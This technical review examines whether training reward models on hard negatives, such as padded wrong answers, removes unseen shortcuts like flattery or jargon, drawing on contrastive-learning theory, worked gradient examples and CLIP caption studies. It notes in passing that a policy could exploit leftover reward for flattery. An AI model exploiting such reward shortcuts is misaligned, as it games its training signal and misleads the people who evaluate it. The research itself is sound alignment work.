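# How far hard negative training generalizes to unseen reward model shortcuts

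## What are hard negatives and shortcuts, and what would count as generalization?

Hard negative training is a way to improve a machine learning model by training it on wrong examples that it currently struggles to tell from right ones. Search engine developers use it to teach their systems which documents do not answer a query. AI developers use it to repair reward models, which score responses to a prompt. Those scores then steer the training of a language model, called the policy. Such repairs usually start from a known fault, and their effect on unknown faults is much harder to establish.

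A familiar fault of reward models is that they prefer longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this with answers to 100 user questions, each written by a language model in a longer and a shorter version. Four open reward models preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for human raters. The researchers then built 1,000 new training pairs in which the language model lengthened an answer that people had rejected, and the reward model was trained to score it below the answer that people had chosen. After this training, the preference for longer versions fell by 15.2 percentage points (with a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.7 to 29.7), and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

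So the repair worked, at least on length. The published results don't show whether the same 1,000 pairs also made the reward models less likely to reward jargon or flattery, because Bharadwaj and colleagues scored each single-fault repair only on its own fault and on RewardBench. The question still matters for current systems. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs in which style and human preference conflict. Four of the five picked the human-preferred answer in less than half of the pairs, and the weakest did so in 20.3 percent.

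### Cues, shortcuts and hard examples

A cue is a surface property of an input that a model can use to predict the label. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several cues in reward models by counting the characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, and bold text in a response. It also measures word overlap between two texts, a cue already known from language-understanding tasks.

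A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the answer right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Testing on more pictures with the original layout could not have exposed this, because sorting by shape and sorting by location give the same answers on them. The test has to use pictures in which location no longer predicts the label.

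Preference data allows the same kind of shortcut. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. Always preferring the list would therefore give the right answer on about two in three of those pairs without any reading of the content. A reward model may learn a shortcut even without an imbalance in the labels. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between score and length in a standard reward model whose training data, according to the paper, contained no explicit preference for length.

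A named cue is one that developers have identified and trained against. An unseen cue is one that no training example was built to counter.

The usual tool against a named cue is the hard negative, a wrong or irrelevant example that the current model has difficulty telling from a right one. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) sets two conditions for a good hard negative. Its true label must differ from that of the reference example (the "anchor"), and the current model must place the two close together. When labels are missing or unreliable, these conditions are hard to meet together, because the examples closest to the anchor are also the most likely to share its label. Lengthened answers carry a similar risk, because the extra text is sometimes useful, and human raters preferred the longer version about a third of the time.

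Whether a negative is hard also depends on the reward model. A padded wrong answer is hard for a model that rewards length but may be easy for one that doesn't.

A hard positive is a correct example whose surface has changed while its meaning or quality has not. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes such examples by rewriting the preferred answer in a pair to neutralize its formatting, wordiness or tone. It leaves the rejected answer unchanged and checks whether the ranking flips. *DynaCF* uses these rewrites only as probes, but hard positives can also serve as training data. If all the long answers in a reward model's training data are bad, the model can fit the data by learning to penalize length. Including long good answers would contradict that rule.

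### Four models that judge text

Much of the evidence on hard negatives comes from systems older than reward models, so it helps to know each system's inputs and outputs.

- A dense retriever takes a question and a large collection of passages, turns each into a list of numbers (a vector), and returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's, as Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*.
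- A natural language inference model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives a label: the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.
- A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives a single number.
- A generative verifier is a language model that takes a question, a response and often a reference answer, and writes a verdict. In the version that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) study in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the verdict is YES or NO.

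All four compare or judge candidate texts, and a wrong text that superficially resembles a right one can mislead any of them. Karpukhin and colleagues, for instance, trained their retriever on passages that a keyword search had ranked highly and that shared most of the question's words but did not contain the answer. Word overlap can make these passages look right, as length can for the padded answers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, treat retrievers and reward models as one class and define failure for both as an irrelevant or rejected text scoring higher than a relevant or chosen one.

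The analogy is limited because a dense retriever must compute its passage vectors before the question is available, whereas a reward model processes the prompt and response together and can compare them in detail. A result about retrievers can suggest what to expect from reward models, but it still needs to be tested on them.

### The two training objectives

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the contrastive loss called InfoNCE. It works like a multiple-choice question in which exactly one of the candidates belongs with the input. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, use a version whose loss on one training example amounts to

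$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp(s_i^-/\tau)}$$

Let $x$ be the anchor (for a retriever, the question), $x^+$ the positive (a relevant passage), and $x_1^-, \dots, x_m^-$ the $m$ negatives. The encoder $f$ turns each of them into a vector of length 1. The similarity of the anchor to the positive is $s^+ = f(x)^\top f(x^+)$, the dot product of their vectors, and its similarity to the $i$-th negative is $s_i^- = f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)$. Both lie between −1 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the positive. Training minimizes the average of $\ell$ over the data.

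A small calculation shows why hard negatives matter. Suppose the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1 and the anchor has similarity 0.8 to the positive, 0.7 to one negative and 0.1 to another. The positive then gets 73 percent of the probability, the closer negative 27 percent, and the distant one less than 0.1 percent. The loss pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to its share, so it pushes the closer one about 400 times as hard as the distant one. Without the closer negative, the loss would be almost zero and the model would learn almost nothing from this example.

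Reward models usually learn from pairs, through the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(R(x_i, y_i^+) - R(x_i, y_i^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $x_i$ is now a prompt, $y_i^+$ is the response people chose, $y_i^-$ is the one they rejected, and $R$ is the reward model's score. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability that the chosen response is better. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −1, where the rejected response scores higher, gives a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. A hard negative for a reward model is a rejected response that produces a small or negative margin.

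The two losses have nearly the same form. Since $\sigma(a-b)$ equals $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$, the Bradley–Terry loss is the other loss with a single wrong candidate and with scores in place of scaled similarities. Neither formula has a term for quality, and a model can lower either loss by using any property that separates the right candidate from the wrong ones.

Generative verifiers can use a simpler training objective. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs to raise the probability of the correct verdict on each response separately, so a bad answer that contains a cue is just another training example labeled NO.

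### How far a repair could reach

The weakest claim of generalization is that a reward model that has learned from training on padded wrong answers not to favor them also doesn't favor them when the padding is worded differently. If one language model wrote all the padding in the training data, the test would use answers that someone else padded, in a different style and on different topics. Zhao and colleagues separated training and test data in this way in their verifier experiment. They trained on 20,000 opening sentences with little or no content and made sure that none of them matched the ten empty responses in their test.

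Near transfer is a stricter standard that requires improvement on new cues from the same family as the named cue. For example, a reward model trained against length might also stop scoring responses higher for additional paragraphs, bullet points or bold type, which, like length, concern the bulk and layout of a response.

Far transfer is improvement on cues from a different family than those used in training. For example, a reward model trained only against length might then reward flattery less, with length and layout held equal. Only this kind of result would suggest that training had weakened the model's general tendency to rely on surface cues. A model could succeed on new wordings or bullet points after learning only a few facts about layout.

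How to group cues into families is a matter of judgment. Tamber and colleagues sort manipulations by what they do to a text, and separate small edits to existing words from the insertion of new sentences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sorts cues by how easily a simple correction inside the reward model removes them, which puts length and expressions of uncertainty in one group and flattery in another. The same result could therefore count as near transfer under one scheme and far transfer under another, so a claim of transfer means little unless the researchers say which cues they grouped together and why.

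A more practical difficulty is leakage, where the training negatives already contain the supposedly unseen cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues print a sample of a lengthened answer about the benefits of exercise that has also become more technical, with better cardiovascular health turned into enhanced "cardiovascular system functionality". Training against answers like that one also trains the reward model, to some degree, against jargon. If the model later gave less credit for jargon, the improvement might look like transfer to an unseen cue even though the negatives had contained it. A clean test has to check the training examples for that cue as well as the test examples.

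### Three outcomes that one score can hide

Even on the named cue, a reward model can score well after repair for several reasons. It may no longer use the cue, it may now penalize the cue (overcorrection), or it may have switched to another cue that happens to correlate with the right answer.

An invented example illustrates the problem. In its test set, the better answer is the longer one in half the pairs and, independently, the more confident one in half the pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that four imaginary reward models rank correctly.

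| Reward model | All pairs | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Better answer more confident | Better answer less confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 75 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Length no longer used | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Length now penalized | 75 | 60 | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Reliance moved to confidence | 75 | 75 | 75 | 90 | 60 |

Overall accuracy is the same in every row. Splitting the results by length, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does on real preference data, identifies the reward model that penalizes length but not the one that now relies on confidence. To find that one, an evaluator has to think of splitting the results by confidence.

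Overcorrection does occur in practice. Fein and colleagues took grade-school mathematics problems and collected three answers to each: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older reward model did better when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, did worse, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Because this compares different reward models rather than one model before and after a repair, it is stronger evidence that the newer models penalize length than that the curation caused the penalty. Bharadwaj and colleagues did compare results before and after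 training against list formatting. Disagreement with human raters on that cue rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. They attribute the rise to overcorrection, but the test had so few questions that the confidence interval includes no change.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name the third outcome and say to expect it because cues are correlated with one another. They examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to forum posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, the responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A reward model that learned to penalize length could therefore end up favoring flattery, even though no training example had taught it to.

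Finer splits of a fixed test set help describe the reward model, but they do not show how a policy trained on its scores will behave. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no measure computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish successful repair, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. (They use "overcorrection" more broadly, for a repair that lowers true quality without shifting the policy onto another cue.) Such measures miss changes in the policy's own responses. In one of their experiments, for example, a length penalty shortened the answers and made the policy overconfident. They recommend measuring at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the policy's responses. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to certify a successful repair, and even a full set of these measurements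 would cover only the cues someone thought to include.

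## What does the training objective do to cues the negatives leave alone?

Hard negatives change a model only through the training loss, so one way to predict their effect on an unseen cue is to work out how the loss depends on cues that the negatives leave alone. Most of the theory on this comes from contrastive learning with images. In 2021 Robinson and colleagues proved that the InfoNCE loss can reach its minimum whether or not a model uses a given feature. They then tested how harder negatives affect features that a model already represents well. In this work, a feature is any property in which inputs differ, such as color or shape, so the same mathematics applies to cues and to meaningful properties.

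### Encoders that ignore a feature can reach the lowest loss

Feature suppression occurs when several features would help a model pick out the positive, but the model uses only some of them. *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke, 2022) gives the example of a batch that contains a picture of a kitten and a picture of a dog. A model can match both pictures to their captions by recognizing the animal, so it will probably drop the other details in the scene. It may later need those details to tell two kittens apart.

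Robinson and colleagues say an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, so nobody could recover the feature from the output. They say it distinguishes a feature if inputs with different values of that feature always produce outputs in separate regions.

Their first proposition assumes an idealized kind of data. The features are statistically independent, and each input determines all of its features. Each feature is uniformly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. The anchor and the positive are two random alterations of one example (crops of a picture, say), and the number of negatives goes to infinity. In that limit the InfoNCE loss equals, up to a constant,

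$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term, alignment, is zero when the encoder gives both versions of an example the same vector. The second, uniformity, is lowest when the vectors of different examples spread evenly over the sphere.

An encoder that outputs only the color of its input achieves the lowest possible loss. Alignment is zero because both versions of an example have the same color. Uniformity is as low as it can be because colors are assumed to be uniform over the sphere, so the outputs are too. By the same argument, an encoder that outputs only the shape reaches the same loss, so a minimal loss doesn't show whether an encoder distinguishes shape or suppresses it.

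Earlier work had attributed feature suppression to imperfect optimization. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) showed that InfoNCE has local minima and saddle points at which an encoder has lost features even though its loss is close to the best possible. Under the assumptions of Robinson and colleagues, even perfect optimization would not prevent suppression. In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proved that the text encoder of an image–text model can likewise reach the optimum and still give a caption the same vector after words are swapped, replaced or added. They also argue that the problem can return when a second edit follows the first, so a negative that rules out one such encoder may not rule out others.

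Real features are neither uniform nor independent, and a cue like length usually correlates with quality, so exact ties are unlikely. Even without exact ties, a low loss is poor evidence that a model has learned every useful feature.

### Holding a feature constant does not choose its replacement

The second proposition is directly relevant to hard negatives. Suppose the anchor, the positive and all the negatives in each comparison have the same shape, though the shape may change between comparisons. Then every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses shape. Minimizing the loss requires the outputs for circles to cover the whole sphere evenly, and likewise for squares, so an input's shape can't be determined from its output. The result holds for any set of features that stay the same within each comparison.

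This is the mathematical case for hard negatives. If right and wrong passages have equal word overlap with the question, an encoder has to use some other feature to tell them apart. The proposition does not determine which one. The color-only construction also works within each group of same-shaped examples, so an encoder that outputs any one of the remaining features minimizes the loss. If those features are the text's meaning and a second cue, an encoder that relies only on the second cue does as well as one that relies on meaning. In the idealized setting of Robinson and colleagues, an encoder trained against one cue is therefore guaranteed to lose that cue but may still rely on another. They do not state this combined result, but it follows from their two proofs.

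### Harder negatives traded one feature for another

To see whether trained networks behave this way, Robinson and colleagues used two image datasets with known features. Trifeature has 100,000 images, each combining one of ten colors, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. For STL-digits, they pasted copies of a handwritten digit over a photograph of an object, so the digit and the object are separate features. They trained 33 encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits with different settings. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict each feature from its output. A low error means the feature is easy to recover from the encoder's output.

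A lower InfoNCE loss was associated with lower error on color and digits, but higher error on shape, texture and photographed objects. Robinson and colleagues say this is probably because color and digits are simple and served as shortcuts. Color was certainly easy, since the classifier could identify it accurately even from an encoder with random weights.

They then made the comparisons harder in two ways. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ gives the closest negatives more influence on the loss. Raising the hardness parameter $\beta$, from the 2020 hard negative sampling method, makes sampled negatives more likely to lie close to the anchor. With easy comparisons, the encoders represented color well but shape and texture poorly. Both changes improved the representation of shape and texture and worsened that of color. On STL-digits, harder comparisons improved the representation of objects and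 worsened that of digits. When the comparisons were too easy, the object was harder to read from a trained encoder than from an untrained one.

Someone repairing a reward model wants it to lose the cue, so that half of the trade would be welcome. The gain in other features is harder to interpret. Trifeature had no second shortcut besides color, so whatever replaced color was bound to be something the researchers wanted. Even so, the encoders always represented texture better than shape, the same preference that convolutional networks show in supervised training. The experiments show that harder negatives redirect learning to other features, but they don't test whether the model learns content when another shortcut is available. The negatives were also hard by the model's own measure of similarity, whereas reward model repairs start from a fault that a developer has identified.

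### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted an encoder to learn new features without losing others. Their method, implicit feature modification, alters the encoder's output vectors during training rather than the images.

1. Encode the anchor, the positive and the negatives as vectors $v$, $v^+$ and $v_i^-$ of length 1.
2. Replace the positive by $v^+ - \varepsilon v$ and each negative by $v_i^- + \varepsilon v$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.1. Of all changes of that size, these raise the loss the most.
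3. Compute the loss again. Because $v$ has length 1, the positive's similarity to the anchor has fallen by exactly $\varepsilon$ and each negative's has risen by $\varepsilon$:

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{\exp\big((s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big((s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\big((s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau\big)}$$

4. Train on the average of the original loss and the altered one.

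The aim is to weaken the features that currently separate the positive from the negatives, so that the encoder has to find additional ones. Suppose again that the temperature is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.8 for the positive and 0.7 and 0.1 for the negatives. The positive gets 73 percent of the probability under the original loss and 27 percent under the altered loss with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The change makes a nearly solved example hard without anyone having to identify the feature that had solved it. It is equivalent to requiring a gap between the positive and the negatives that is wider by $2\varepsilon$.

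On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of all three features (color, shape and texture) at each of three temperatures. Changing the temperature or using hard negatives alone had improved some features while worsening others. The gains elsewhere were smaller. On STL-digits, the readout of objects improved slightly and the readout of digits did not get worse. On ImageNet100, a benchmark with 100 classes of photographs, accuracy rose from 80.4 percent to 81.1 percent at the best setting. On lung scans of 9,180 people, the share of variance explained in one breathing measure rose from 0.566 to 0.615. The altered loss alone did about as well as the standard loss, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two.

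There is no direct way to tell which features the method has weakened, and Robinson and colleagues write that it is poorly suited to single-pixel shortcuts. These tests show that it reduces suppression, but not that it prevents it.

### Which features training settles on

If many encoders minimize a loss, something other than the loss determines which one training finds. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, using a linear model and a loss closely related to InfoNCE. When the output vector is too short to hold every feature, some minimizers still represent the class of an image. However, the minimizer with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most across examples, and drops the class if it is not among them. Gradient descent favors simple solutions in many settings, but researchers still disagree about the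 exact form of that bias for losses of this type.

A longer output vector should therefore help, and Xue and colleagues found that it did when they added a random bit to CIFAR-100 photographs as an easy but irrelevant feature. As they widened the network and its output, class accuracy rose from 23.5 to 57.4 percent, though a wider network also has more capacity, which may account for some of this. They also proved that a longer vector doesn't help when the random alterations disturb the class more than the irrelevant features. Other details of training also matter a great deal. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) compares two standard contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, on images that combine photographs with digits. The score for reading the photograph's class was 0.10 with SimCLR, the same as guessing among ten classes, and 0.77 with MoCo-v2.

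Recent theory is even less favorable. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) divides the hidden properties of each example into a part that the positive always shares with the anchor and a part that varies between them. With ordinary negatives, an encoder that exaggerates the shared part reaches a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves the true distances. Even a slight exaggeration brings positives closer together, and it barely reduces uniformity. A cue that correct pairs always share could gain weight in this way even in a network with enough capacity to represent every feature.

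Negatives that also match on the shared part remove this advantage. The faithful encoder then minimizes the objective, but so do other encoders. In simulations, Zaliaduonis and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the true properties they could recover from a general-purpose network's output.

- When positives varied in every property, the network recovered at least 99 percent.
- When positives always shared one property, it recovered between 5 and 25 percent in four of five simulated datasets and 72 percent in the fifth.
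- With negatives that shared the property as well, it recovered 60 to 65 percent.
- Networks designed to invert the process that had generated the data recovered at least 88 percent, even with ordinary negatives.

These results also limit the claim that every minimizer suppresses what the candidates share. The claim requires that positives match in every feature and that the remaining features can fill the sphere on their own. In the setting of Zaliaduonis and colleagues, the positives differ in some properties, and some minimizers still keep the shared part. A hard negative may therefore erase a cue or only stop the model from gaining by it, and finding out which requires measuring trained models.

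*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account of ordinary supervised learning, which is closer to how verifiers learn. It treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimizes the length of the rule's description plus the length of the data's description given the rule. More data can rule out a trivial shortcut, because listing its mistakes takes a longer description, but it can also make a complicated and unreliable cue worth learning, so less data is sometimes safer. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks selected features in the order this theory predicts. By the same reasoning, hard negatives lengthen the total description for the cue they target, and training then favors the rule with the next shortest total, whether or not it is the intended one.

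### One gradient step on a reward model

Reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry loss, so the results on InfoNCE do not apply to them directly. A small invented example can take their place. Let the reward be

$$R = w_q\, q + w_A\, a + w_B\, b$$

where $q$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, $a$ is 1 if the answer carries cue A (say, padding), and $b$ is 1 if it carries cue B (say, flattery). The training pair consists of a plain good answer, which people chose, and a padded bad answer, which they rejected. With starting weights of 1, 2 and 2, the good answer scores 1 and the bad one scores 2, so the margin is −1.

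A gradient step changes each weight by $\eta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$ times the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in the corresponding property. With a learning rate of $\eta = 1$ (set large to make the changes easy to see), the factor is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

| Property | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
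| Cue A (padding) | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Cue B (flattery) | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The reward model now ranks this pair correctly, but it still gives a flattering bad answer 2.00 points and a plain good answer 1.73. The weight on flattery has not changed because the two answers in the pair do not differ in flattery. It would also have stayed the same if both had been flattering.

After a second step on the same pair, the weight on quality is 2.12 and the plain good answer beats the flattering bad one, but the weight on flattery is still 2.00. Of two equally good answers, the flattering one still gets two extra points, which a policy could learn to exploit. A test of accuracy on flattery could mislead an evaluator into thinking the shortcut had been repaired. Detecting the remaining bias requires comparing answers of equal quality.

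Meanwhile, the weight on padding keeps falling. It drops below zero at the eleventh step, and the reward model starts to penalize padding. The loss never reaches zero, so this overcorrection grows with every step unless hard positives push the weight back up.

### A constant cue affects the two losses differently

In the Bradley–Terry example, a cue that both answers share cancels out of the margin, so its weight doesn't change. InfoNCE can remove such a cue from the encoder entirely because the encoder's vectors have a fixed length.

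A cue that the anchor and all the candidates share adds the same amount to every similarity, and this amount also cancels in the InfoNCE fraction. But the vectors have length 1, so encoding the shared cue leaves less room for everything else. If the cue takes up half of the squared length, it halves every difference between similarities. Suppose that without the cue, the positive has a similarity of 0.8 and a single negative has 0.7. At a temperature of 0.1, adding the cue shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 and lowers the positive's probability from 73 to 62 percent. Dropping the cue therefore lowers the loss.

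Unlike a contrastive encoder's embedding, a reward model's score has no fixed norm that cues must share. If developers match chosen and rejected responses for length, those pairs don't teach the reward model to favor length, but they also don't remove a preference for it from earlier training. Matching that suppresses a cue in a contrastive encoder may therefore leave it in place in a reward model. To lower the cue's weight, the training data needs pairs in which the rejected response has more of the cue.

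### Transfer depends on shared representation

The example gave each cue a weight of its own. An actual reward model usually computes its score from a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that a language model produces for the prompt and response, and in that list the cues can overlap. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be vectors of length 1 that mark the directions in which padding and flattery shift the representation, and let $c = u_A^\top u_B$ be their overlap. Quality has its own direction $e_q$, at right angles to both. The reward is the dot product of a weight vector $w$ with the representation, so flattery earns $w^\top u_B$ points. A step on the same training pair changes this by

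$$\Delta (w^\top u_B) = \eta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,(e_q - u_A)^\top u_B = -\,\eta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,c$$

The points for padding change by $-\eta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The points for flattery thus fall by $c$ times as much. If both cues start at 2.00 and the learning rate is again 1, the first step has these results:

| Overlap $c$ | Points for padding after the step | Points for flattery after the step |
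|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.63 |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 1.27 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.27 | 2.37 |

A negative overlap between the two cues makes the reward model rely more on the second. An overlap between the second cue and quality has the same effect, because the training step raises the score of everything that points toward the good answer. This is one way a repair could shift a reward model from relying on length to relying on confidence, the kind of substitution that Lamparth and colleagues warn about.

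The general rule comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They assume that training changes only the final linear layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. One small step on a training pair then changes the reward of any other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\;\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

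where $h$ is the hidden representation and the angle brackets denote a dot product. Whatever is identical in the two training representations cancels. And because every step adds a multiple of some such difference, the weight in a direction at right angles to all of them stays where it started, however long the training lasts (unless the developers also shrink all weights, as they often do).

Training against one cue should therefore reduce reliance on another to the extent that the model represents the two in overlapping directions. Near transfer from length to bullet points is plausible if the language model encodes both partly as the amount of text. Far transfer from length to flattery would also need a shared direction, perhaps one for words that add nothing to the answer. Grouping cues into families helps predict transfer only to the extent that the groups match how the model represents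 the cues, and training on the same pairs may transfer in one reward model but not in another.

Razin and colleagues have evidence for a modest version of this. They compared explicit and implicit reward models built from the same language models, with the same data and loss. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden representation. An implicit one computes its score from the probability the language model assigns to each word or word fragment in the response, so it depends more on the exact wording. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones were right about 2 percent of the time, far below chance. The learned preference carried over to new wording only in the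 models that score a representation of meaning.

That test used new wordings of the same content, the weakest form of generalization, and language models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In a broader test on chat data, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, explicit reward models were again more robust, but they too lost accuracy on paraphrased and translated answers. The rule is also limited by its assumption that representations stay fixed. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters and still found what the rule predicts, but changes to the representations add terms to the rule and could bring two cues closer together or move them apart during the repair. Developers can test the prediction on reward models in use by measuring the overlap between cues before and after a repair.

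## What do image–text models learn from altered captions?

In theory, a hard negative pushes a model toward any property that separates right answers from wrong ones in the training data, whether or not that property is meaning. Image–text models provide a large practical test of this. From 2022 on, researchers made hard negatives by altering captions, and others then checked what the models had learned.

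CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best known of these models. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and it scores a match by the similarity of the vectors they produce. During training it has to pick the right caption for each image in a batch, and the right image for each caption. Most captions in a batch describe different scenes, so recognizing a few words is usually enough, as in the kitten and dog example from Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke.

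*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) measured how little CLIP depends on word order. On COCO, a collection of photographs with captions written by people, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50 percent of the images, and for 34 percent after the researchers shuffled all the words in every caption. When it had to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", it was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes this fault to how CLIP matches images to text, not to either encoder alone.

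### Swapped words as hard negatives

Yuksekgonul and colleagues responded with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that they trained further on two kinds of hard negatives:

1. Software swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases within a COCO caption. This gives up to five wrong versions of each caption, and each pass through the data uses one of them.
2. For each image, the batch also includes one of the three most similar images in the collection, with its own captions.

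A swapped caption has no matching image, so it enters only the part of the loss in which the model picks a caption for an image. As a control, the researchers trained CLIP on COCO without swapped captions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object does what to which | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Which object has which attribute | 50 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
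| Word order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 50 | 91 |

Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, fell only slightly, from 75 to 72 percent. But all four tests used wrong captions made by moving words around, the same method the researchers had used to make the training negatives.

### Finding the wrong caption without the image

Captions altered by simple rules often read badly. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran two models on existing tests without showing them the images. One, Vera, estimates whether a statement is plausible, and the other checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, the better of the two beat all 17 CLIP models tested. Vera chose the right caption in 83 percent of the attribute pairs, compared with NegCLIP's 71 percent. It scored only 62 percent on the test of which object does what, so implausibility as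 Vera measures it can't fully explain NegCLIP's 81 percent there.

The researchers then built a fairer test, SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote fluent wrong captions, people removed those that still fitted the image, and an algorithm discarded examples until neither text-only model could beat chance. With 7,512 examples left, Hsieh and colleagues trained new versions of NegCLIP on one kind of negative at a time and tested each on old-style and fluent captions. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

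| Negatives used in training | Old style, word replaced | Old style, words swapped | Old style, "no" or "not" added | Fluent, word replaced | Fluent, words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Word replaced | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 |
| Words swapped | 82.9 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| "No" or "not" added | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 |

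Training on swapped words raised accuracy by 26 points on old-style swaps but by only 5 on fluent swaps, although the control scored about the same on both. For replaced words, the gains were 17 and 3.5 points. In both cases, the gain on fluent captions was about a fifth of the gain on old-style ones. People scored about 99 percent on the fluent captions.

The negation row is an unusually clear case of training that improved only what it targeted. Accuracy on negated captions became nearly perfect, while every other score stayed within a point of the control. The model could succeed by treating "no" and "not" as signs of a wrong caption, because real captions seldom contain them. Later attempts to teach negation have also had trouble. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), some models fine-tuned on synthetic negation data then matched text with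 unrelated images.

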